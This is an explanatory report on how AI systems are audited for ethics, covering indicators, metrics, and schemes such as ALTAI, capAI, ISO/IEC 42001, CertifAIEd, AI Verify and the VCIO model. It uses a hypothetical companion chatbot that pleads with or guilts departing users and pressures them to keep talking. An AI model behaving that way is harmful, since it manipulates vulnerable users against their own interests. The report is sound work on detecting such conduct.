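# Measuring ethical properties of AI systems through audit indicators

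## What an audit indicator is and what it can show

An audit indicator is an observable sign that an auditor takes as evidence about a quality of an AI system that nobody can observe directly, such as fairness or respect for a user's freedom to decide. An auditor can count how often a system turns down equally qualified applicants from two groups, or how often it argues with a user who wants to end a conversation, and use the count to draw conclusions about the quality. Modern auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to give investors audited accounts (Mökander, 2023, *Auditing of AI*). Financial auditors check sums of money against rules that accountants have refined ever since, while auditors of AI ethics mostly must first decide what to count.

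### A chatbot to audit

A hypothetical small company sells a chatbot as a phone app. People ask it for advice about money, health and quarrels at work, and many also talk to it in the evening for companionship. The app stores earlier conversations and sends a notification when a user has stayed away for a while. The basic version is free, and the company earns money from subscriptions. It rents access to the underlying language model from a larger developer, which runs the model in its own data centres.

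Someone might ask an auditor whether a chatbot manipulates its users, whether it respects their daily rhythms of sleep, work and rest, and whether it wastes resources. Manipulation is hard to measure because the same words can be fair persuasion in one conversation and pressure in another, depending on what the user knows, wants and fears. Respect for daily rhythms is hard to measure because the right standard differs from person to person. A message at three in the morning disturbs a schoolteacher but may suit a nurse on the night shift. Resource use has agreed physical units, but the model's developer owns the meters, and somebody must decide which machines and which stages of the work to count.

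### What an audit is and who carries it out

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, with a reported result. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it similarly but also requires the process to be independent and documented. The criteria may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own policies, but they must exist before the audit starts. If the chatbot company has promised that its product will never use guilt to keep a user talking, an auditor can compare transcripts with that promise. Without a promise, law or standard to compare them with, the auditor could only describe what the chatbot wrote.

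Testing a system is therefore not enough on its own to count as an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish two activities that an audit can combine. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, for instance that the company deletes conversations after 30 days. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

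ISO sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, examines it. For example, a health insurer might examine the organisation's chatbot before offering it to members. In a third-party audit, an independent body such as a certifier or government agency conducts the examination.

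The choice of auditor involves a trade-off between access and credibility. The chatbot company's own staff can read every log, but they work for the firm that profits from long conversations. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies seldom share the results. Independent examiners, however, often lack the access they need to assess risk, according to Brundage and colleagues, who propose giving them confidential material under strict controls. Mökander reports the objection that even external audits are not independent enough when the technology company being audited commissions them.

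Research on AI auditing mostly favours internal audits. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Nearly 75% of the 58 use an internal approach, most have no independent external auditor, and more than half don't specify who the auditor is. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits resemble evaluations more than audits as aviation uses the term. About two-thirds of the documents propose a method without applying an existing one, so the figures reflect what researchers propose more than what companies do.

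### Procedures and behaviour

An auditor can examine the company or the chatbot. Mökander calls an audit of the company process-oriented. It looks at how the company trains staff, tests releases, handles complaints and decides what to ship. In a technology-oriented audit, the auditor feeds inputs to the system and studies the outputs, much as social scientists have long tested employers for discrimination. In one experiment Mökander describes, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were alike except for the name, which they could do without asking the employers for permission or reading their hiring policies. Applications with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

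Testing behaviour in this way works without the company's cooperation and shows what the system does under the test conditions, but it reveals little about why. A review of procedures can find the cause, such as a bonus scheme that rewards the chatbot's designers for minutes of use, but it can miss the behaviour altogether. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that governance audits can become disconnected from technical reality, and they cannot assure technical safety on their own. The chatbot company could have an ethics board, a written policy against manipulation and a certificate for its management system, and still sell a product that pleads with people not to log off. Mökander recommends including tests of outputs in the wider review of procedures. Indicators are useful in both output tests and procedural reviews, though most of those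 relevant to the three questions about the chatbot concern behaviour.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Eight terms carry most of the work. A car insurer that wants to charge safe drivers less needs all of them.

| Term | Meaning | The insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Property (or construct) | The abstract quality to judge, which nobody can observe directly | Safe driving |
| Indicator | An observable sign that an auditor takes as evidence about a property | Hard braking |
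| Metric | The defined, repeatable calculation that gives an indicator its value | Hard stops per 100 kilometres, from the motion sensor in the driver's phone |
| Threshold | The value of an indicator at which the verdict changes | The rate above which a driver loses the discount |
| Reliability | How far repeated measurements of the same thing agree | Two phones in the same car give the same count |
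| Validity | How far the evidence supports reading a measurement as a measurement of the property | Drivers with high counts do turn out to cause more accidents |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, which testers run on many systems for comparison | The written driving test, with the same questions and answer key for every candidate |
| Judge model | A language model that labels or scores the outputs of the system under test | An examiner with a marking sheet, if a language model did the examiner's job |

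People often confuse indicators with metrics. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026), a review of how scientists judge research software, gives the example of stars on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code and users can mark projects they like. The number of stars is a good metric because anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer. But counting stars can't establish whether they indicate that a program has advanced science. That requires other evidence, such as a study of who used the program and for what.

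A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Two phones in a courier's van may record the same number of hard stops, yet that number may reflect crowded streets more than careless driving. Validity, however, requires reliability. If the two phones gave wildly different counts for one journey, an insurer could not use either of them to judge the driver. An auditor therefore needs to know that a measurement is consistent before asking what it measures. Statistics can be used to check consistency, and several distinct kinds of evidence can help establish what is being measured. Judge models need both checks too, since a language model that labels transcripts as manipulative is a measuring instrument and can be erratic or consistently wrong.

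### Which indicators already exist

The fullest inventory of indicators for AI ethics is *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at McGill University and Google Research. They looked for peer-reviewed computing papers that propose a way to measure whether an AI system adheres to one of eleven ethical principles, which they took from an earlier survey of ethics guidelines. They searched two large computing libraries, followed citations and asked three experts for additions, then screened 1,618 papers by title and abstract, read 593 in full and kept 257. From these they extracted 791 measures, a term they use to cover both the indicator and its metric. For each measure, they recorded the principle, the part of the system it concerns, any criterion for interpreting the result, and the harm it is meant to warn of.

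Paper collection for the review ended in February 2024, and the database search covered publications only up to August 2023. The review also leaves out preprints. Because it concentrates on systems built for a single application, it only marginally covers chatbots that run on general-purpose models. Gaps in its inventory may since have been filled.

About 90% of the measures belong to four principles. Fairness has 367, transparency 167, privacy 112 and trust 84, with a few counted under more than one heading. The other seven principles, which include dignity, sustainability, and freedom and autonomy, have 79 in total, 17 of them for sustainability. An auditor of a hiring system can choose among hundreds of fairness measures, but two of the three questions about the chatbot, manipulation and waste, fall under autonomy and sustainability, which have few measures. The third, respect for daily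 rhythms, is not among the eleven principles. The later search by Davis and colleagues, from November 2024, found a similar pattern. The ten qualities assessed most often in their 58 documents start with technical performance and include neither autonomy nor sustainability.

The measures also cluster on certain parts of the system. About 57% concern the model, 43% its outputs, and 25% the interaction between outputs and users (one measure can count under several parts). Only 3% cover the full system. Davis and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier review, cite this figure as a sign of over-reliance on testing individual parts. Most of the sustainability measures are in that 3%, because total energy use includes every part of the system.

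#### From attribute to hazard to harm

To work out what an auditor can learn from each measure, Rismani and colleagues borrow a chain of concepts from system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to the way parts and people interact. An attribute is an observable feature of the system or one of its parts. Measurement gives the attribute a value, and a criterion sets the range of acceptable values. If the value falls outside that range, the system is in a hazardous state. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, which is what people actually suffer because the system is in use.

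For the chatbot, the attribute might be how it replies when a user says goodbye. The metric is the share of goodbyes it answers by pleading or trying to make the user feel guilty, and the criterion might be a limit of one in a hundred (an invented figure). Above that limit, there is a hazard that people stay in conversations under pressure. The harm would be a particular user sleeping badly or coming to feel responsible for an app's feelings.

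The review includes measures close to all three of the auditor's questions. The acceptance rate is the share of a system's suggestions that users follow. It relates to the hazard of undue influence or over-reliance, and the harm is a loss of agency. On its own, it is a weak indicator of manipulation, since people also follow good advice. The HONEST score is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content, which signals a hazard to users' well-being. Energy per sample measures resource use. The tester calculates it by dividing the power the hardware draws by the number of samples it processes per second. The hazard is excessive consumption, and the harm is to the environment.

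#### Where the chain breaks

Only 213 of the 791 measures, or 26.9%, come with an explicit criterion. For the rest, an auditor gets a number but no guidance on whether it is acceptable. Most of the stated criteria concern fairness and require parity between groups. Exact parity is rarely feasible, so practitioners use rules of thumb, such as requiring the selection rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged one. Criteria for transparency tend to be even vaguer. For example, the requirement that good explanations be "stable" doesn't specify how much change an auditor should tolerate.

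The last link is weaker. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a single component to harm that users later experienced. The measures can still be useful, and the harms may be real. The HONEST score detects offensive text, and it is reasonable to expect that such text upsets people. But the score is based on the text alone, so finding out how readers were affected requires evidence from the readers.

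Users' self-reports make up 17.3% of the measures, but the reviewers often could not tell which hazard or harm the answers signal, because what people think of a system may not match how it performs. A user whom the chatbot skilfully pressures may well report being very satisfied with it. Apart from a few papers that track energy or emissions, none of the 257 discusses how its measures could support long-term monitoring, even though a habit such as talking to an app until two in the morning takes weeks to form.

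Suppose a chatbot pleads with departing users in 20 of 100 test conversations, and the limit is one in a hundred. The auditor can report a hazard with some confidence. To say that the chatbot has harmed its users, the auditor would need evidence from the users themselves, gathered over the months in which they use it.

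## Existing schemes for evaluating the ethics of AI systems

An auditor needs criteria to start, and a company that sells a companion chatbot may never have written any. The auditor can then borrow them from one of the schemes that governments, standards bodies and researchers have drawn up since about 2019. These schemes differ mainly in what they examine: some cover how an organisation manages its AI, and others rely on documents it submits. Very few include measurements of what the system does, so a company can earn a certificate without any examiner having talked to its chatbot.

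The first two schemes in the table are closer to impact assessments than to audits. *Putting AI ethics to work*, a review of AI ethics tools, distinguishes between the two. Impact assessments, which date back to American environmental law of around 1970, are done before or during development and are meant to predict consequences, while audits examine records of what an organisation has done. An auditor can use the questions from these two schemes but has to gather the evidence separately.

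| Scheme | Who wrote or runs it | What it examines | Who checks | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Expert group appointed by the European Commission | The development team's answers | The team itself | Completed checklist |
| Ethical Impact Assessment | UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture | The project team's answers | The team itself | Written assessment |
| capAI | Researchers at Oxford and Bologna | Procedures and the documents that record them | The company, or an outside body | Internal protocol, datasheet, public scorecard |
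| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission | The organisation's management of AI | Certification body | Certificate for the organisation |
| Ethical AI Certification | Alliance for Audited Media | A media company's use of AI | The Alliance | Certificate |
| CertifAIEd | IEEE, an engineers' association | Documents about a product and its maker | An assessor, then a separate certifier | Score and certificate |
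| Z-Inspection | Network of researchers | The system in its setting of use | Team from several disciplines | Report with recommendations |
| AI Verify | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Procedures, with technical tests alongside | The company, sometimes with a testing firm | Summary report |

### Questionnaires for the development team

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) is based on ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that the group ran a pilot and then turned the guidelines' seven principles into a booklet of questions in July 2020. The principles are human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, environmental and societal well-being, and accountability.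 A development team writes down what it has done about each question.

Of the eight schemes, ALTAI fits the companion chatbot best. Under human agency, the team has to consider whether its system could create attachment, encourage addictive behaviour or manipulate users, and what the team has done to reduce each risk. Under environmental well-being, the team has to say whether it has a way to evaluate the system's impact, such as its energy use and carbon emissions.

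However, a company cannot fail the checklist, whatever it answers. The chatbot company could complete it by writing that its product encourages attachment and that it has taken no measures. The 2024 survey reports criticism that ALTAI contains no assessment criterion and leaves businesses to judge themselves. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for building ethics checks around what users need, cites a review that also criticises ALTAI for giving organisations no guidance on how far their ethics work has developed and for offering few recommendations that industry could act on.

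The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) needs to be adapted to the system being assessed. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied it to a driver-assistance system that was still in development. They found most of it applicable but concluded that they could disregard specific parts on human agency and transparency. For a companion chatbot, human agency matters most. Borg and colleagues recommend versions for different stages of a system's life, adaptations for different domains, and the removal of duplicate questions. An auditor who uses ALTAI should record which questions the company skipped and why, since a company could skip a question because it is awkward rather than irrelevant.

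UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, published in 2023, puts into practice the AI ethics recommendation that its member states adopted in 2021. It is mainly for public bodies that buy or build AI. The project team first describes the system and considers whether AI is a proportionate way to reach the goal, a question that commercial auditors rarely get to raise. The team then works through the recommendation's principles, including fairness, sustainability, privacy and human oversight, and records the possible effects on people. UNESCO issues no certificate. As with ALTAI, the value of the result depends on how candid the team is.

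### Schemes that examine procedures

*capAI* is a procedure for checking whether an AI system conforms to the EU's AI Act. Its first version dates from March 2022, two years before the EU adopted the Act, so companies using that version have to check its legal references against the final text. The procedure is meant for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment software, but *capAI* also recommends it to providers of low-risk systems as a voluntary code.

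The core of capAI is an internal protocol of 40 items that covers a system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. Each item is a statement, such as "the company has set up a complaints process", that one of four people inside the company has to confirm. The project manager confirms 15 items, the product owner 12, the top manager responsible for AI seven and the data scientist six. Most items require a supporting document, often a short description.

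The process also produces a datasheet with the information that the Act requires for the EU's public register of high-risk systems, and an optional scorecard for customers, which covers the system's purpose, the company's values, the data and the people responsible. The sample scorecard, for an invented shopping recommender, lists fairness, transparency and inclusion as the company's values, names a contact for complaints and gives the date of the next update. It contains no measurement of how the recommender treats people, although capAI suggests adding a numerical risk score.

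ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which it governs its AI. The organisation assesses the risks and impacts of its systems, selects from an annex of 38 controls, justifies any it leaves out, and audits itself regularly. A certification body then checks that the management system exists and works, and returns each year to check it again while the certificate is valid. The organisation sets its own objectives, so two companies with the same certificate can sell very different chatbots. A company that has already worked through AI Verify can reuse some of that effort, because AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* includes a mapping to the standard.

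Some industries have their own certificates. The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), which has long verified the circulation figures of North American newspapers and magazines, now also sells an Ethical AI Certification, which it says helps companies prioritise "transparency, accountability and ethical best practices" when they adopt AI. On 29 October 2026 its British counterpart, ABC UK, announced a partnership to bring the certificate to media and advertising companies abroad (*ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*). The certificate is intended for consumers, advertisers and regulators who want to know whether a publisher uses AI responsibly. It would matter to the chatbot company only if the company moved into media or advertising.

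### A certificate for a product

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) certifies individual products, services and systems under the name CertifAIEd. Its four suites of criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. According to IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification*, an IEEE-authorised assessor first meets the company and agrees on the scope. Together they profile the values the product affects and the risks it poses, and this profile determines which criteria apply. The company collects evidence, the assessor comments on it, and the company submits a document called a Case for Ethics. A separate certifier reviews this and related material, then either suggests improvements or issues the certificate.

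The separate certifier is a safeguard, because the assessor has by then spent weeks helping the company make its case. But the certifier reviews a file that the company wrote, and the company also helped set its own risk profile, which affects how many requirements the product must meet. Under the transparency criteria, which IEEE (2022) published as an *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency*, a low-impact product has to meet only the smallest subset of requirements, while a product likely to harm people's health or well-being has to meet all of them. A company could present its chatbot as light entertainment, while an auditor who had read its late-night conversations might place it in the highest class.

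For each requirement, the specification lists the evidence to submit and a scale from 1 to 5. The usual pass mark is 3, which means that the product meets baseline requirements, though riskier elements may need a higher score. Most of the evidence is documents. To show good governance, for example, a company submits an organisation chart, a list of designated positions and proof that it takes part in industry initiatives. The parallel criteria for privacy, also from IEEE (2022), require an operations manual, another organisation chart and a certificate from another quality scheme. A few items relate more closely to the system's behaviour. Under "confidence in system behavior", the company has to log what the system does with each input and report the accuracy of its parts. Those logs would be useful to an auditor, but the specification has no rule for deciding which logged behaviour is unacceptable.

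The transparency criteria mention manipulation under "behavioral obfuscation", one of the factors that work against transparency. The main text describes this factor as hiding side effects such as pollution, and adds that it also covers "attempts to deceive or manipulate humans in any way". The annex turns the factor into a requirement that does not mention manipulation. The company must log all behaviour that may affect third parties and must not cover it up. A user whom a chatbot pressures into staying is not a third party, so the company could satisfy the requirement without examining any conversations for manipulation. The reference to pollution also concerns only concealment, so a product that polluted heavily but openly would pass. The published specification covers only the top of three levels of criteria, and the more detailed levels may go further.

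IEEE states that its certification assesses "ethics governance" during design and implementation, and does not present it as a test of conduct. It names Vienna as the first city to earn the certification. By November 2024, 167 people in 28 countries had qualified as assessors, according to an announcement by the IEEE Standards Association. The same announcement presented a joint specification with other organisations that adds social and environmental well-being to the subjects covered. IEEE keeps a public registry of certified products.

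In 2026, CertifAIEd also has a cheaper tier. After a licensed assessor carries out a basic review, the company may list its product as "assessed with" CertifAIEd for $499 a year. Upgrading to full certification costs $2,999, less the listing fee. IEEE says that these basic assessments do not meet the requirements for certification. Consumers who see the two logos in an app store may not notice the difference, so an auditor who comes across the name should ask whether the product is certified or only assessed.

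### Schemes that examine the system in use

Roberto Zicari and colleagues developed Z-Inspection, which relies on a team of outside experts instead of a form. Engineers, ethicists, lawyers and specialists in the field of use first check that none of them has a conflict of interest. They then work out scenarios of how people will use the system, look for ethical tensions in them, and relate each problem to the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI. As *E-LENS* notes, Z-Inspection takes its definition of trustworthy AI from the same expert group that wrote ALTAI. One team applied the process to software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Z-Inspection produces recommendations specific to one system, which suits a hard case but makes it difficult to compare two chatbots.

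Singapore's scheme goes furthest towards testing. The government's information and media agency (IMDA) released the AI Verify framework in 2022 for older kinds of AI and has since extended it to generative AI. The agency's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, now publishes the framework. It contains 11 principles. Each principle has desired outcomes, each outcome has processes that should bring it about, and each process has evidence that the company has carried it out. To take an invented example, if the outcome were that users know they are talking to software, the process might be to show a notice at the start of every conversation, and the evidence might be a screenshot. According to the AI Verify Foundation, a company can fill in the checks with a software tool that produces a summary report. The framework also includes technical tests to complement the process checks.

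AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a 2025 pilot in which organisations worked with specialist firms to test generative AI applications already in use. Ten of the 17 applications involved a multi-turn chatbot. The five risks that the firms tested most often were accuracy, content safety, unfair bias, reputation and regulatory compliance (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). Manipulation and energy use were not among them. Only five of the applications served customers or the public. Most of the others served specialists inside an organisation, who are less likely than a lonely user to come under emotional pressure from a chatbot. The pilot therefore shows that outside firms can test running products, but it offers little guidance for testing a companion app. The foundation also advises testers to use language models as judges only "with skill and caution".

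Singapore has added to the scheme since then. In July 2026 IMDA issued a standard for an "infocard", a label meant to help consumers who use AI chatbots (Singapore Business Review, *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency*, 2026). In October it released a starter kit for testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The kit covers the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). On the same day IMDA announced that it would accredit testing firms (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). Accreditation matters because a company that hires its own tester can otherwise choose the most lenient one.

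### What the schemes contain on manipulation, time and energy

The next table covers the three questions about the chatbot. It lists individual items from ALTAI, CertifAIEd and capAI, and the heading or principle under which an auditor would have to look in the other schemes.

| Scheme | Manipulation | Users' time and attention | Energy or water |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Question on whether the system could manipulate users | Question on attachment and addictive behaviour | Question on evaluating environmental impact, such as energy use and carbon |
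| CertifAIEd (transparency suite) | Named in a description, "attempts to deceive or manipulate humans", but not in the requirement | None | Only the concealment of side effects "such as pollution" |
| capAI | None of the 40 items | None of the 40 items | Item 9: the company has assessed the "overall environmental impact" |
| AI Verify | No principle of its own | No principle of its own | Part of the principle on societal and environmental well-being |
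| ISO/IEC 42001 | No control of its own | No control of its own | Environmental impact, as an objective that a company may choose |
| UNESCO | No heading of its own | No heading of its own | Sustainability is a heading |
| Z-Inspection | Through the EU requirements | Through the EU requirements | Through the EU requirements |
| Alliance for Audited Media | Absent from its summary of the certificate | Absent from the summary | Separate sustainability certificate |

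Most rows in the table cover energy, usually as a duty to assess the impact and never as a limit. Only ALTAI has a separate question on manipulation. Users' time is covered least, and nothing in the table restricts when a product may interrupt people, such as a chatbot sending a notification at three in the morning. The closest match is ALTAI's question on addictive behaviour, which concerns how strongly a product draws people in.

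The gap on manipulation also exists for a practical reason, which is that most of these schemes aim to cover every AI system, from credit scoring to medical imaging, and most such systems do not converse with users. The capAI document mentions chatbots as systems that may involve manipulation risks, but only when it summarises the draft law, which would have required providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. Such disclosure would not stop a companion chatbot from pleading with its users to stay.

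### How practitioners would choose

A panel of experts chose ALTAI's principles, and people who build AI might have chosen differently. The EU-funded research project AIOLIA tested this on six European cases concerning human behaviour and cognition. In each case, an academic partner and one or more industrial partners defined the ethics principles that mattered for a particular system and practical measures to implement them. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor et al., 2026) compares the resulting 12 principles with ALTAI's seven requirements.

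Five of the practitioners' principles match ALTAI directly: robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. Most of the differences concern people. ALTAI treats human agency and oversight as a single requirement, while the practitioners listed human oversight, user autonomy, and over-reliance and loss of skills separately. Separating them would help in assessing the chatbot, because a company may have good oversight, with staff who can switch the system off at any moment, and still pressure its users. If both were assessed under one heading, good oversight could hide poor user autonomy. The practitioners also used "safety" mainly to mean the safety of users, while ALTAI uses it to mean the safety of the system.

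The environment is missing from the practitioners' list. One case included well-being, but this meant individual well-being, whereas ALTAI's requirement concerns society and the environment. The project's focus on behaviour and cognition may explain the omission, and six cases is a small sample. Still, product teams allowed to choose the audit criteria might well leave out the question about wasted resources.

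Bayerl and colleagues conclude that practitioners' concerns resemble those in the established frameworks, but that the frameworks' neat structure does not hold in practice. Auditability, for instance, appeared as a component of robustness, accountability or harm avoidance, depending on the case. An auditor therefore risks double counting. If three principles each include auditability, a company with excellent logs gets credit for them three times.

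The six cases also produced 175 practical measures, 101 technical and 74 organisational, such as access controls, staff training, and human review of decisions with serious consequences. An auditor can check whether a company has put such measures in place, but finding out whether they work requires an indicator for the property they are supposed to protect.

### Whether good procedures are enough

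The argument for examining procedures is that AI systems vary widely. No single test of behaviour would suit a companion chatbot, a recruitment tool and a braking system, but the companies that make them can all define responsibilities, record decisions and handle complaints. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) sees promise in ethics audits for similar reasons, because regular and transparent procedures contribute to good governance and attention to ethics at the design stage can prevent harm.

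Procedures also last longer than test results. The chatbot company rents its language model, which the developer may replace at any time. If an auditor tests the chatbot in March and the developer replaces the model with a new version in April, the March results no longer describe the product. A rule that the company must repeat the test before it moves users to a new model would still apply. The capAI protocol includes several such procedures, including a plan for monitoring whether the model's performance decays, a strategy for updates and a schedule of ethical reviews. The protocol is also useful when something goes wrong, because it shows who approved what and a company may have to disclose it in a legal dispute.

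One objection to capAI is that a system can pass and still behave badly, as its own items show. Item 8 requires the company to define performance criteria for its system, and later items require evidence that the model meets them. These items allow the company to choose the average length of an evening session as its criterion, in which case a model that pleads with users to stay would score better than one that lets them go. Item 7 does require an assessment against the company's ethical values, but the company picks the values, and its own project manager confirms that the assessment took place. Item 9 similarly requires an assessment of resource use, but the system would satisfy it whether the assessment found enormous energy use or very little.

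capAI assumes that a standardised, auditable process can avoid the most common failures. This is plausible for failures caused by carelessness, such as forgetting to test on older users. It is much less plausible when the behaviour earns money, because a company can follow the procedure exactly and still release a manipulative product. Mökander is more guarded, finding that ethics audits have serious conceptual, technical and institutional limits, but that well-designed ones help organisations find and reduce some of the risks. He also warns that, without a shared understanding of what an ethics audit is, claiming that a system has passed one can create "a false sense of security".

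Some schemes avoid this problem by starting from behaviour. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires published selection rates for different groups, and HumaneBench, a benchmark for chatbots, scores replies for how well they respect a user's attention and well-being. Such schemes cover far fewer properties than ALTAI, and somebody must first decide what counts as bad behaviour. The choice between the two approaches can also depend on who takes part. One of the AIOLIA teams observed that data scientists tend to favour technical solutions, while lawyers tend to favour governance.

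For the companion chatbot, the auditor does best to combine these schemes. ALTAI has usable questions on manipulation, attachment and energy, and the auditor can require a measured value with each answer where the checklist would accept a description. If the company also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the auditor has some reason to believe it manages changes to its product in an orderly way. The auditor should then ask for the results of the tests the company ran when the model last changed, and read the conversations those results are based on.

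## From a value to something an auditor can observe

Suppose the chatbot company promises that its product will be honest about being software. Before an auditor can check transcripts against that promise, somebody has to decide which moments in a conversation matter, which replies are acceptable and how many conversations to read. For example, a user might ask the chatbot to play a sea captain and then ask the captain whether he is human. The promise doesn't specify whether "yes" would be a lie, so two auditors could judge that reply differently and report different results from the same transcripts.

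Two published methods divide this work into steps. One comes from a German group of engineers, philosophers and social scientists who were mostly concerned with the ethical choices involved in measurement. Machine learning researchers borrowed the other from the social sciences because they doubted whether many AI tests measure what people think they do.

### The four levels of the VCIO model

By 2020, organisations had published well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines, and nearly all named values such as privacy, fairness and transparency. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) was an attempt to make such values checkable. VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, led the group with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation.

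VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern that should guide people's actions. A criterion defines when a system fulfils or violates the value. Each indicator is a question that bears on a criterion. The observables are the possible answers an auditor might find, ordered from best to worst.

One column of the group's table for transparency shows the steps from the value to something an auditor can observe. Transparency here means that people can explain and interpret the system, including its model and data. One of its three criteria is disclosure of the origin of data sets, and the first indicator under that criterion is "Is the data's origin documented?" The best answer is comprehensive logging of all training and operating data, with version control. The middle answer is logging and version control through an intermediary, such as a data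 supplier. The worst is no logging, with data that nobody controls or documents. The chatbot company rents its model, so for the training data it could give the middle answer at best, and only if the model's developer keeps logs.

Even this short column reflects several debatable decisions. The criterion is about disclosure, but the indicator is about documentation, and a company can document everything without disclosing any of it. (Other indicators in the table cover who has access.) The answers could also be ranked differently. A supplier's logs might deserve more trust than the company's own, because the supplier has less to gain from making them look good.

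### Why no level follows from the one above

The AI Ethics Impact Group expected such disputes. It holds that nobody can logically deduce criteria from values, indicators from criteria, or observables from indicators. In its words, "the normative load runs through all four levels", so people have to argue about what is right at each level, drawing on relevant scientific and technical knowledge. For example, people can easily agree that technology should be sustainable, but choosing resource depletion as the criterion is a second ethical decision, and choosing what to measure is a third, which also depends on the available data.

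The group's best example, taken from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, is a lake. Everyone around it wants good water quality, but some people want to drink the water, while the fishers want it to sustain the food chain of the fish. Phosphate level is an indicator for both, but a low level suits the drinkers better than it suits the fish. People could therefore agree on the phosphate level and still disagree about whether the lake is in good condition.

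The same measurement can count for or against an AI system, depending on the ethical criterion. For example, an auditor could measure how often a companion chatbot suggests that a user talk to a friend or relative instead. A high rate counts in the chatbot's favour if the criterion is that users keep their human relationships, but against it if the criterion is that lonely people get the company they came for, because a user may feel sent away. The rate therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the criterion.

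When values conflict, the group wants either the regulator to negotiate a ranking for the particular use with the people affected, or users to choose by their own preferences. It admits that its tables are unfinished and not detailed enough to apply directly.

### From the model to a label and a standard

The group proposed to show the results on a label with one grade, from A to G, for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. It modelled the label on the energy label for household appliances, as the project's leader, Sebastian Hallensleben, explained to VDE (2022). A system would have the same grades in every use, but the grades required would depend on the use. The group assesses each use separately by how much harm the system could do and how far people depend on its decisions. The same recommendation algorithm might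 choose clothing advertisements or control access to medicines, and only the second use would call for high grades.

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the model into a standard, VDE SPEC 90012. The standard has five values, because environmental sustainability has become a criterion under fairness. It leaves companies, users and governments to set minimum grades.

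The question about the origin of the data is worded the same, but the answers have changed. An A now requires structured datasheets that record who collected the data, how they collected it and how they handled it afterwards. Incomplete datasheets, unstructured notes and general remarks about origin earn lower grades, and no documentation earns a G. This grade no longer depends on whether the company or its supplier keeps the records. A company whose supplier kept complete logs and datasheets would have got the middle answer in 2020 and could get an A in 2022 without changing anything. Several people worked on both versions, and the value and the question stayed the same, so the change in the answers is good evidence that observables do not follow from indicators.

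It therefore matters who decides what each grade should require. In 2020 the group wanted an extensive negotiation with all stakeholders, but VDE's procedure for this kind of standard does not require all potential stakeholders to take part. Hauschke and Hildebrandt list 17 experts as the project group. Nine of them worked for BASF, Siemens or SAP, and none worked for a consumer organisation.

The standard would be of limited use for the chatbot. The indicator closest to manipulation is about nudging, meaning subtle measures that steer a user's choice without the user noticing, but it covers only how people consent to the use of their data. A company can get the top grade by having the consent process examined for nudging, telling people what the examination found, taking precautions and making privacy the default, regardless of what its chatbot says to them afterwards. Another indicator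 grades the share of renewable energy in the data centres used for development, from at least 99% for the top grades to under 20% for a G. Because it doesn't measure total consumption, a company could use ten times as much electricity and keep its grade if the renewable share stayed the same.

According to the Spanish trade publication Casadomo (2024), the joint specification that IEEE announced in November 2024 draws on the standard and grades systems on six principles, whereas traditional assessments only give a pass or fail.

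#### The KIT extension

In 2025 Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, added a level of principles between values and criteria and renamed the model VPCIO. For them, a value is a state worth having, and a principle is a guide to how people should act. They keep three values (well-being, justice and understanding) and treat transparency, privacy, accountability and reliability as principles. The extra level helps an auditor because a company can hardly breach well-being, but it can fail to act on a principle such as "enhancing autonomy".

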